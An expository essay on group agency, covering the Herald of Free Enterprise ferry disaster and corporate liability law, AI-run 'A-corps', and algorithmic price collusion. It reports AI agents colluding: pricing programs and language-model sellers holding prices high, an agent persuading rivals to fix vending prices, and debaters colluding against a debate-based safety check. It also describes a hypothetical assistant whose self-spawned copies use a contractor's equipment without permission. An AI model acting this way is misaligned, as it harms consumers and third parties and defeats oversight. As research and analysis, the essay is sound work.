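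Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a condition. A *non-trivial agent* must respond rationally to its utility and must also follow different rules of behaviour in at least two situations. This condition excludes the rock and the broken thermostat, but not a device that changes its behaviour haphazardly whenever its situation changes. Such a device still maximises a constant utility, and it behaves differently in different situations. To exclude it, the definition would also have to require a utility that makes some of the available actions worse than others, as the utilities in the robot and pollution examples generally do.

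Abel and colleagues doubt that any definition can settle such cases by itself. They argue that an observer must first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Different decisions give different answers about the same system. The random dictatorship fits this view, since the country counts as an agent if one looks at a single draw but not if one looks across many. Some of these decisions still suit a given purpose better than others. For example, someone planning a pollution tax that will outlast the current dictators has good reason to look across draws.

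The choice of variables matters too. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and three co-authors object that Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent in one causal model and none in another that is essentially the same. They replace the yes-or-no answer with a scale based on how accurately they can predict behaviour by assuming a goal.

### Groups whose members never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups cannot be non-trivial agents. The result applies when every member follows a fixed rule, whatever else changes in the world. Members may react to events, as an ordinary thermostat reacts to cold, but they must not change how they react. The translation must also match every situation in the simple model to some possible intervention on the real system, and it must keep apart any two observations that differ in the detailed model.

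An office with two automatic heaters shows why the last condition is necessary. One heater comes on below 15 degrees and the other below 10. Suppose the simple model records only whether the weather is "cold", meaning below 15. In a harsher winter, both heaters are on together more often in "cold" weather, so the building seems to have changed its policy, although neither heater has changed its rule. If the model records exact temperatures, the apparent change disappears, because the office does the same thing at 8 degrees as it always did.

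The proof follows the same reasoning. If no member's rule changes, the group's response to a given observation cannot change either, and a valid abstraction has to reproduce that response.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this type could help with AI safety methods such as *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can see the flaws in their answers. Debate may fail if the debaters collude and, in effect, become one agent with a different aim. But the theorem does not cover debaters that adapt to each other in training. It is also unclear how the theorem applies after training, when a language model's internal settings are fixed but the model can still act differently after reading about a new situation. Whether that counts as a new rule or as the old rule with a new input depends on how the modeller chooses the variables.

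### From simulated voters to AI agents

Jørgensen and colleagues describe the pollution study as a proof of concept. They made up the citizens' preferences, assumed the form of the countries' utility functions, and tested no real institution or AI system. Because their models describe equilibria, they do not capture AI agents that keep changing strategy in response to one another.

The definition depends only on a group's behaviour, not on shared intentions or anything else inside the group. This is convenient for AI systems whose workings are obscure, but it makes the mechanism test harder to apply, because a successful forecast does not show what keeps a group on course. *Explaining collective agency* argues on philosophical grounds against treating organised groups as black boxes in this way, and for attending to what individual members intend.

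Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied a different test to actual AI agents. He used information theory to measure whether a group has structure beyond that of its separate members. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the task, in which groups of ten agents had to propose whole numbers that added up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of their group or one another's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Asking them to think about the other agents stabilised the group's behaviour, and giving each agent its own persona made their roles more distinct. Riedl concludes that instructions can turn a mere collection of agents into an integrated collective. But he set the target himself and gave all the agents the same task, so the experiment could not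 show whether a group can acquire a goal that its members lack.

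## A ferry company on trial: the Herald of Free Enterprise

A court trying a company cannot rerun events with one detail changed, as researchers can with a simulation. It must decide from the record of what happened whether the company itself did wrong or only some of the people in it did.

On the evening of 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British car ferry bound for Dover, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the vehicle deck, which had no inner walls to hold it back, and the ship capsized minutes after leaving the harbour. The British government's page on the case, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193, five more than the official inquiry confirmed later that year.

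### How the doors came to be open

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, traced what each member of the crew had done. The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, normally closed the doors, but he had gone to his cabin for a break and slept through the call to stations. The bosun, his immediate superior, walked off the deck and left the doors open because closing them had never been one of his duties. The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, was supposed to make sure the doors were secure. He said he thought he had seen Stanley coming, but Sheen concluded that Sabel, who had been seriously injured, was mistaken. Captain David Lewry could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed someone had closed them.

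Much of this was normal practice. The company, which traded as Townsend Thoresen, had instructed the officer in charge of loading to ensure that the bow doors were secure when the ship left port. But he also had to be on the bridge for departure, and the ship carried one officer fewer on the Zeebrugge route than on the Calais route. Closing the doors took less than three minutes, so he could have waited, but Sheen found that officers always felt under pressure to leave as soon as loading ended. They came to think they had done their duty if someone was at the controls, ready to close the doors. Standing orders told the captain to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless a head of department reported a problem. If the man who was meant to close the doors was asleep in his cabin, the captain could therefore hear nothing and assume that they were shut.

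Officers adapted to the staffing and the timetable by sailing without a check on the ferry's doors. Because the ships nearly always arrived safely, this became normal practice without anyone having decided that it should.

Managers did decide to hurry departures. In August 1986 the operations manager at Zeebrugge complained in a memo that staff seemed satisfied when a ship left two or three minutes early. He wanted fully loaded ships to leave 15 minutes early, and told staff to press the first officer if he was too slow. On the night of the disaster the Herald left five minutes late.

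The company's captains had also asked for a warning light. In 1983 a sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, had sailed from Dover with its doors open after its assistant bosun fell asleep. In 1985 one of its captains suggested lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. One manager replied, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" Another asked whether the bridge needed an indicator to show that the crewman was "awake and sober". Further requests in 1986 were also unsuccessful. Sheen counted five earlier occasions when a company ship had gone to sea with its doors open. Managers who knew of some of these had not warned the other captains. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted lights to the Herald's sister ships.

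This looks like an unintended outcome, though a represented goal, early departure, made it more likely. Someone who treated Townsend Thoresen as a single profit-seeking agent would have predicted the hurry, but would also have expected the company to install the lights, which cost very little compared with a ferry. Ferries did sail with open doors more than once, but managers had not seriously tried to prevent it.

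Sheen suspended the certificates of Lewry and Sabel, but also blamed everyone in management up to the board of directors. "From top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness," he wrote. His recommendations changed the rules for ferries fairly quickly. Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, shows the transport secretary listing a new Merchant Shipping Act and eight sets of regulations by April 1990, before the criminal trial had begun.

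### Why the prosecution failed

Prosecutors charged the company, by then renamed P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven individuals with manslaughter. Lawyers had long doubted that a company could commit this crime, since old legal authorities defined it as the killing of one human being by another. Mr Justice Turner ruled that a company could commit it. But in October 1990 he directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, and the prosecution dropped the cases against the other two.

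The obstacle was the *identification doctrine*, under which an English court could convict a company of a crime like manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will" was personally guilty. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords had held that a shop manager was too junior. Stanley and Sabel were also too junior. Turner found too little evidence that any of the senior defendants had ignored a risk that would have been obvious to a careful person in the same post. The prosecution also could not add up several managers' smaller faults to make one large fault.

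The doctrine made large companies harder to convict than small ones. An English court first convicted a company of manslaughter in 1994, after four teenagers drowned on a canoe trip in Lyme Bay. The company, OLL Ltd, was small enough for its managing director to run it himself, and the jury convicted him too. At Townsend Thoresen, the people who knew about the doors did not control the budget. That division of work helped cause the deaths and later protected the company in court.

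### Can a company intend or know anything?

Peter French offered a way around this problem by proposing that a company's organisation chart and decision rules give it intentions of its own. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), he imagined executives of Gulf Oil voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for his vote. But if they follow the company's procedure and the result fits its established policy, Gulf Oil has joined the cartel for its own reasons, which may not be any executive's private reasons.

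The argument fits the cartel better than the ferry. Nobody at Townsend Thoresen voted to sail with the doors open, and the company's written instruction required them to be closed. French later added that a company that learns it has caused harm and does not change can be blamed as if it had intended the harm. That comes closer to the Herald, given the earlier sailings with open doors. But it treats a failure to correct a problem as an intention, and the managers who joked about the warning light hardly intended a ship to sink.

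An American court instead considered what a company's employees knew collectively. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second another part and a third the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The appeals court upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability because no one person knew everything.

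Pooling knowledge in this way could have helped the prosecution of the ferry company, but perhaps not enough. The bosun knew that the doors were open when he walked away, the captain knew that the ship was leaving, and managers ashore knew that ships had sailed with open doors before. Together these facts show that the company had reason to check, but not that it knew the doors were still open at departure, because nobody on board had looked. American courts have also been wary of combining employees' innocent states of mind into a guilty one. In the Bank of New England case, prosecutors still had to prove that the bank had broken the law wilfully, which they could do by showing that it was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to use collective knowledge as proof that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

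Manuel Velasquez thinks it is a mistake to hold companies morally responsible at all. In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), he argues that people are to blame for an act only if they originate it, which means forming the intention and moving their own bodies to carry it out. A company has no body to move. Its policies may influence what a clerk signs, but the clerk does the signing. Velasquez also warns that if a court blames the company, the people who did wrong can escape blame, while the fine falls on shareholders and workers who did nothing. P&O's shareholders could have been an example, because P&O had bought the ferry business only weeks before the disaster.

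List and Pettit reply in *Group Agency*, using the Herald as one of their examples. A *responsibility gap* arises when a group does something for which a single person would deserve serious blame, but each member has a partial excuse, such as ignorance, pressure from above or a small share in the result. If only individuals can be blamed in law, people have a reason to organise their work so that such gaps appear. List and Pettit therefore hold a group responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can form judgments about what is at stake, and controls what it does. They add that members may still be guilty of their own part when the group is blamed.

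They compare a group's control over what its members do to the temperature of boiling water in a sealed flask. One molecule cracks the glass, but the temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, Stanley's sleep let the Herald sail with its doors open, but the company's procedures made it likely that some crewman's lapse would eventually let that happen.

The comparison with temperature answers Velasquez on causes better than on blame, since temperature causes things without deserving punishment. The gap in blame may also not exist. Perhaps nobody at Townsend Thoresen was guilty enough to be convicted of manslaughter, and the blame seems too small only because we expect more of it when 193 people have died. The argument from incentives is harder to dismiss. A company that expects to be penalised for bad procedures has a reason to improve them, even if group agents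 are fictions.

### How the law changed

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed the need to find one guilty director. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. A jury may consider whether attitudes, policies or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure, which fits Sheen's findings closely. But senior management's part must be a substantial element of the breach. The penalties are an unlimited fine, an order to put the failings right and an order to publicise the conviction. Individuals cannot be guilty under the Act, though prosecutors can still charge them with gross negligence manslaughter.

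The government expected between ten and thirteen prosecutions a year, but in the Act's first fifteen years prosecutors won only a few dozen convictions, mostly of small and medium-sized firms. The first, in 2011, was of Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, a company with eight employees, after a trench collapsed on a young geologist. Under the Act, prosecutors no longer have to identify one guilty individual, but they still have to show fault among senior managers. That requirement probably explains part of this pattern, since in a large company the worst failings may lie several levels below the people who run it.

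For most other crimes, English law still starts from the identification doctrine, but Parliament has loosened it. Since December 2023, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act, a company is guilty of fraud, bribery and many other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within their authority. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed to extend this rule to all offences. Since September 2025, a large organisation can also be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud that its staff or agents commit to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent such fraud. American federal law goes further: a company can be guilty of a crime committed by any employee acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

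### The same gap when the agent is a machine

List argues that companies and AI systems raise the same problem, because both can be goal-directed agents, distinct from any human being, that make decisions with serious consequences. He even suggests that group agency can be understood as a special case of artificial intelligence. But a moral agent needs more than goals. It must also be able to reason about what it ought to do. List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if an arrangement is in place to transfer liability for what they do. Checking that such an arrangement exists seems much easier than checking that a system functions as a moral agent.

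In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want to make AI systems themselves answerable. In their example, a household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, and those copies consult other companies' models. Months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's equipment without permission. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

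Tracing every AI agent's action to a person would help, but Arbel and colleagues think it would not be enough, since people often cannot foresee or supervise what their AI agents do. They compare relying on it alone to a legal system that could punish an employer for an employee's murders but never the employee. To deter an AI agent, the authorities must also know where one agent ends and the next begins. Suppose they always punish Anna for what her identical twin Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, the punishment has no effect on Betty. If the twins share all their goals and do not mind which twin achieves them, punishing one has little effect on either, because the other can carry on. Penalties must therefore fall on all the systems that share a set of goals, which could be one system or a thousand.

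Their solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a legal entity run by AI agents and owned by publicly identified people. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager holds a secret digital key and issues limited permissions to other AI systems. One might be allowed to read network settings, for example, and another to spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses check each permission against a public register. Every action taken with a valid permission legally counts as the A-corp's own, so an A-corp could not argue, as a company can, that a junior agent had exceeded its authority. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that act in public, because a pedestrian hit by an automated car cannot check the car's credentials beforehand.

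### Would liability produce stable goals?

For two reasons, Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to work out for themselves which AI systems share a goal, so no one else will have to.

The first is incentive. An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve any goal, and an A-corp that commits a wrong may lose both in court. A manager that wants to book a flight to Istanbul will hesitate to give full control to a copy instructed to book one to Copenhagen, because the copy could spend the budget. It might let the copy compare taxi fares, then give it more permissions as trust grows. Control should therefore end up with systems that share the manager's goals, while others do limited work in return for some of the resources.

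Managers will sometimes trust the wrong system, and selection then works against their A-corp. If two systems with full control have different goals, each has a reason to spend the A-corp's money before the other does. The A-corp runs out of money, can no longer pay for computing power, and stops running. The A-corps that survive should be those whose controlling systems have compatible goals. Arbel and colleagues compare this to competition among ordinary firms, and expect developers and users to learn which models manage A-corps well.

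If they are right, a coherent A-corp would have a selected-for goal in a fairly strict sense, with a describable mechanism behind it. So far the case for this rests on reasoning. Arbel and colleagues have built an interactive simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. It tests whether a model responds to incentives, but not whether competition among A-corps produces stable goals.

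The comparison with ordinary firms is less reassuring than they suggest. P&O dropped the Townsend Thoresen name and went on running ferries from Dover. Wells Fargo kept its sales goals for years while its own managers disagreed about them. Competition removes firms that run out of money, but a firm can be confused about its aims for a long time before that happens. An A-corp might fail faster, since AI systems can spend money quickly, but a profitable one could survive much internal conflict.

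Liability is also bad at weeding out A-corps that risk rare disasters. Suppose a shortcut saves an A-corp $1,000 on each job but has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $50 million of damage. The average damage is $5,000 per job, so nobody should take the shortcut. But if the A-corp is worth only $1 million, including its future business, that is the most it can lose, so its own average loss is $100 per job. After 1,000 jobs, about 90% of the A-corps that took the shortcut would have had no accident, and each would be $1 million richer than a careful competitor. Similarly, ferry officers who left without checking the doors saved a few minutes on every trip and almost always arrived safely.

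Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability at first, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They would let courts hold owners personally liable when an A-corp has too little capital, and would consider unlimited liability if experience showed the need. Either change would help with damage the owners could afford to pay for, but would do little about a catastrophe that cost more than anyone's fortune, which is the kind of harm that writers on automated firms beyond human control fear most.

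Even if selection works as Arbel and colleagues expect, it favours A-corps with coherent goals, whatever those goals are. They expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its AI managers, and its human owners may not know or share those goals. On the divergence test, such an A-corp would be a stronger case than the ferry company, where nobody wanted the ship to sail with its doors open. It would also be better at planning around the law. If it faced a heavy penalty, it might take more care, or it might move its riskiest work to a second A-corp with hardly any assets. Registration fees and capital requirements would make that move more expensive, and courts could hold the owners liable if they detected it. Human owners already use subsidiaries in this way, and courts do not always catch them.

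## Petrol stations and pricing software: a market result no seller chose

A company has directors and a procedure for making decisions, so a court at least knows whom to question. The sellers in a market have no common procedure; each sets its own price, and the general price level results from their separate choices. If a market can have a goal at all, whatever keeps it moving towards that goal must lie in how the sellers react to one another.

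Petrol stations in Germany must report every price change to a government office within a minute, and drivers can compare prices on their phones. In 2017, pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available to these stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that profit margins rose where competing stations adopted the software.

### What happened at the pumps

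A working-paper version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), uses minute-by-minute petrol prices at 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. The researchers subtracted taxes and the regional wholesale price to get each station's margin, which averaged about 8 cents a litre at stations without the software.

Nobody publishes a list of stations that use pricing software, so the researchers had to infer adoption from how stations set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, summarises the final method. For each station, they looked for sudden changes in how often it changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to the local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this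 standard, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopted the software tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so comparing them directly with other stations would be misleading. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can make the software cheaper to install, and its decision to do so should not depend on conditions at any one station. The estimates would still be biased if head offices changed other pricing policies at the same time.

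On this basis, adopting the software raised margins by about 15%, with a much stronger effect at stations that had a competitor in their postcode. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, in which case they rose by almost 40%. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained about as much as the rest.

The 40% figure is quite uncertain. In the 2020 working paper, the estimated increase in two-station markets was 3.2 cents a litre, but the margin of error runs from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents. Both stations had adopted the software in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 such markets. In the first version of the study, Assad and the same co-authors estimated the increase at 28%.

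Once both stations in one of these markets had adopted pricing software, the probability that a station would match its rival's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but stations did not follow price rises any faster. The station that was usually more expensive almost stopped undercutting the cheaper one, which makes sense if a price cut no longer wins customers for long.

Assad and colleagues do not know which software the stations used, or whether rivals bought it from the same supplier. A company that a trade magazine had named as a supplier told them it had never been active in Germany. They stress that they have no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software company.

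### How two learning programs keep prices high

Economists speak of *tacit collusion* when sellers hold prices up by responding to each other's price cuts, without any agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn to do this by themselves. Their main simulation has two sellers who choose prices at the same moment, round after round. Supplying one unit costs each of them €1 (the currency is only for illustration). If their prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is

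*e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (*e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + *e*^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither. The formula gives the following profits per round for every 100 potential customers.

| | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | €1.47 | €1.47 | €22 | €22 |
| Both charge more | €1.78 | €1.78 | €32 | €32 |
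| Seller 1 cuts its price | €1.58 | €1.78 | €35 | €21 |
| Seller 2 responds | €1.55 | €1.55 | €25 | €25 |
| Highest joint profit | €1.92 | €1.92 | €34 | €34 |

At the competitive price, neither seller gains by changing its price alone. At €1.78, seller 1 can gain €3 by cutting its price for one round. But if seller 2 responds in the next round, seller 1 earns €7 less than before, and its earnings stay lower until prices recover.

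Neither program knows any of this at the start. Each keeps a table with an entry for every pair of prices that the sellers might have charged in the last round and every price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices, that makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry estimates all future profit, and counts each round's profit at 95% of the value of the one before. After each round, the program corrects one entry:

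new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

Suppose both sellers charge €1.78, and seller 1's table values a cut to €1.58 at €660, which is too high. The program tries the cut and earns €35. Because seller 2 is about to respond, the best entry for the next round is only €620. The corrected estimate is 0.85 × 660 + 0.15 × (35 + 0.95 × 620), or about €655, and further attempts bring it down towards €624. Staying at €1.78 earns €32 a round indefinitely, which is worth 32/(1 − 0.95) = €640, so the program eventually stops cutting its price.

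The programs learn by experimenting. They start by choosing prices at random and do so less often over time. Nobody tells them to collude, and they cannot communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the *profit gain*, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the highest joint profit. Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs had profit gains of 70% to 90%. The average was 85% in the main setting, 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports that profits also stay high when demand rises and falls and the sellers can see it.

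The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both sellers had been charging €1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price about 13%, to roughly €1.55. The first program also kept its price low once the researchers stopped controlling it, although its rival's last price had been high. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of such cuts lost money for the seller that made them, typically 3–4% of its future profit.

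Economists call the low prices a "punishment", but the word describes only what the programs do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that describing AI agents as "colluding" does not imply any intent.

### Have the programs learned a strategy or made a mistake?

Some critics think the programs keep prices high because they have not explored enough. A program might try a low price in a round when its rival's price is also low, earn little, and never try that price again. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, report that Abada and Lambin moved prices towards the competitive level by forcing programs to explore. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a similar problem among programs that trade financial assets, where early bad luck can make aggressive trading look worse than it is. In *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud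 den Boer and two co-authors examined how this type of learner works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

Calvano and colleagues found little for a cleverer seller to exploit, although the critics' view implies that better software might bring prices down by profiting from a rival's mistakes. After learning, each program did as well as it could against the other in about half of the main simulations, and the average loss from imperfect play was about 0.2%. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, set nearly competitive prices, and programs that gave little weight to future profit came close to doing the same. After a small price cut, both programs cut prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain if prices simply drift back to their earlier level.

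These replies show that the high prices depend on the threat of a response. They do not show that programs would arrive at the same strategies if they explored differently, since a program can respond perfectly to a rival that has learned badly.

The petrol study offers some evidence on this question. If the stations had merely failed to compete, their margins should have risen straight away, but Assad and colleagues found a clear increase only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The first-year estimates were lower but too imprecise to rule out an earlier rise.

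It is also unclear whether stations could have learned the way the simulated programs did, because those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. In the 2020 working paper, stations whose pricing habits changed went from about six price changes a day to nine. If each change were one round, half a million rounds at nine a day would take about 150 years. Real software can learn from past data before a station starts using it, but nobody outside the suppliers knows how closely it resembles the simulated programs.

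Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, argue that prices can also rise without collusion or error when firms commit to simple rules for reacting to rivals. If a shop knows that a faster competitor will always undercut it by 10 cents, it gains little by lowering its own price. On this account, prices should rise most where only one seller has the faster technology. The German margins did not rise at all in that case, so the explanation seems to fit petrol stations poorly, though it may fit other markets.

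### Sellers that use language models

Language models are trained on text that describes price wars, whereas the learners of 2020 had only their own tables to work from. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let agents based on such models set prices in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. The agents saw past prices and sales and could write plans for themselves. They reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, although their instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. A reminder that lower prices usually sell more goods led to lower prices than a warning not to undermine profitability. The agents often wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid price wars, but a model's written reasons may not be the real cause of its choices.

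Language models can also divide up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which simulated firms with lasting memory came to specialise in different goods, even when they could not talk to each other.

In other tests the sellers could communicate. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* that AI sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages, and that pressure from simulated superiors affected how much they colluded. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, described a contest between agents running vending machines. One agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It persuaded all three rivals to fix prices, for example at $2.50 for standard items.

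In the vending test, one agent proposed the scheme and the others accepted, so the members' choices fully explain the outcome. The silent cases are harder to explain this way and harder to prosecute.

### What competition law forbids

Competition authorities mostly look for communication between rivals, because high prices alone do not prove collusion. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a firm that adopted pricing software independently would not break competition law in most countries, even if the result was tacit collusion. The legal position is different when rivals use software as a go-between, because a supplier that collects confidential data from competing firms and recommends prices to all of them can act as the hub of a cartel.

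American cases since then have depended on this difference. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, and would train its models only on confidential data at least a year old. In August 2025, by contrast, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, because buying it independently did not restrain trade. Since January 2026, California has explicitly banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, as well as coercing others into following the prices it recommends.

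None of these rules clearly covers two sellers whose separate programs learn to respond to each other's price cuts. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets and flag programs whose responses to a rival's price cut keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues ran a similar test when they forced one program to cut its price. But a competitive seller also matches price cuts, so regulators would have to look at the whole pattern, including whether prices go back up.

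### Order without a designer

Economists have long known that markets can produce results nobody planned. Adam Smith's "invisible hand" is the best-known account of this, though Smith also warned that people in the same trade seldom meet without plotting to raise prices. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) explains how unplanned results come about. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

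Hayek later called the market a *spontaneous order*. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in the 1970s, he contrasted it with an organisation, which serves the purposes of whoever set it up. He thought the market had no purpose of its own, because nobody set it up, and that its participants use it for many different ends.

Prices can do this only if they reflect what people know and want. Hadfield and Koh point out that independent mistakes by AI shopping agents should cancel out in a large market. But if the agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces, prices may stop reflecting what customers want. The petrol market shows another weakness. Germany made petrol prices public to help drivers and increase competition, but the same data let pricing software detect a rival's price cut almost immediately.

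Hayek's argument leaves open whether a market might behave *as if* it had a purpose. Economists often assume something similar when they model all the consumers in a country as one *representative individual* with stable preferences. This assumption can fail even for buyers, who do not collude.

Suppose a refiner owns 60 litres of petrol and a baker owns 60 loaves. The refiner always consumes three litres with each loaf, and the baker three loaves with each litre. They can trade with the outside world at the going prices. A loaf costs €1 throughout, while petrol rises from €1 to €3 a litre.

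| | Petrol at €1 | Petrol at €3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refiner buys or keeps | 45 litres, 15 loaves | 54 litres, 18 loaves |
| Baker buys or keeps | 15 litres, 45 loaves | 10 litres, 30 loaves |
| Total | 60 litres, 60 loaves | 64 litres, 48 loaves |

The price of petrol has tripled, but the pair consume more of it because the increase makes the refiner richer. A single rational consumer could not have made both choices. At the old prices, the pair had €120 and could have bought 64 litres and 48 loaves for €112, but they chose 60 of each. At the new prices, they had €240, exactly enough to buy 60 of each again, but they chose 64 litres and 48 loaves. Each person's choices are consistent, but together the pair seem to prefer each combination to the other.

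In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the rationality of individual consumers puts almost no limits on their combined demand. The result applies to economies with at least as many consumers as goods, and leaves aside prices close to zero. Combined demand must change without jumps as prices change and stay the same if all prices double, and the value of what people want to buy must equal the value of what they want to sell. Any pattern that meets these conditions can come from some set of rational consumers. The result resembles Arrow's theorem about voting, but it needs only people who trade at given prices, not a voting rule.

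The British economist Alan Kirman argued in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) that even if an imaginary consumer matches a country's total purchases today, the match may fail when a tax or policy changes. The imaginary consumer may even prefer one situation to another when every real consumer prefers the reverse. An economist who mistook its preferences for the group's own would then conclude that the group strongly disagrees with its members, when the group has no such preferences.

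The theorem shows that combined demand *can* be irregular, but actual demand may still be regular. Kirman thought that differences between people might make it more so. If so, the regularity comes from the spread of incomes and tastes, and is not evidence that the market has a mind.

### The kind of goal a market can have

A market as a whole has no charter, sales target or plan, so it has no represented goal. Each petrol station's software sets prices to increase its owner's profit, but nothing in the market specifies a 40% higher margin for every station.

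A model of two colluding programs that respond to each other does better on the prediction test than one that treats them as a single agent seeking the highest joint profit. The single-agent model predicts high prices and the recovery after a price cut, but it fails when one seller has lower costs. A single owner would shift sales to the cheaper supplier. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the less efficient seller instead received a disproportionate share of the gain, which somewhat reduced joint profit.

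In the simulated market, the high price is a selected-for goal, though a fragile one, as well as an unintended outcome. Each program keeps the responses that have been profitable and drops the others, and the remaining responses steer the programs back to the high price and keep it there. In simulations of online marketplaces, rules that show sellers who cut prices to more shoppers can restore much of the competition, though simple rules may not be enough when the programs weigh future profit heavily.

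The evidence from the petrol stations supports a weaker conclusion. Showing selection would require evidence that software which keeps prices high was displacing other software, and the German study did not examine this. Where only one of two stations adopted the software, margins in that market did not rise, so the first adopter had no obvious advantage over its neighbour. The result was also fairly close to what the sellers wanted. Drivers paid more, and although no owner is known to have planned this, most would have welcomed it.

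Market selection can in principle produce a result that neither buyers nor sellers want. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot perfectly tell ordinary machines from those that copy themselves fastest, the fast copiers take over, and human consumption falls to zero.

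## The claim that companies are already misaligned superintelligences

Several writers compare companies to machines that no longer serve people, like the fast copiers in Ely and Szentes's model.

The comparison is older than AI safety research. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (first published in 1950, later revised), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned against handing decisions to machines that follow instructions literally. He extended the warning to government bureaus, armies and corporations, which he called "machines of flesh and blood". He compared both kinds of machine to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's horror story. The paw grants a couple's wish for £200 by killing their son, whose employer then pays them the money.

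In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers applied a textbook definition of an intelligent agent to companies and concluded that they meet it. He thought there was very little risk of robots taking over the world, but he sketched a dystopia in which companies subjugate people without wiping them out, much as people keep chickens and dairy cows. He did not consider this future inevitable.

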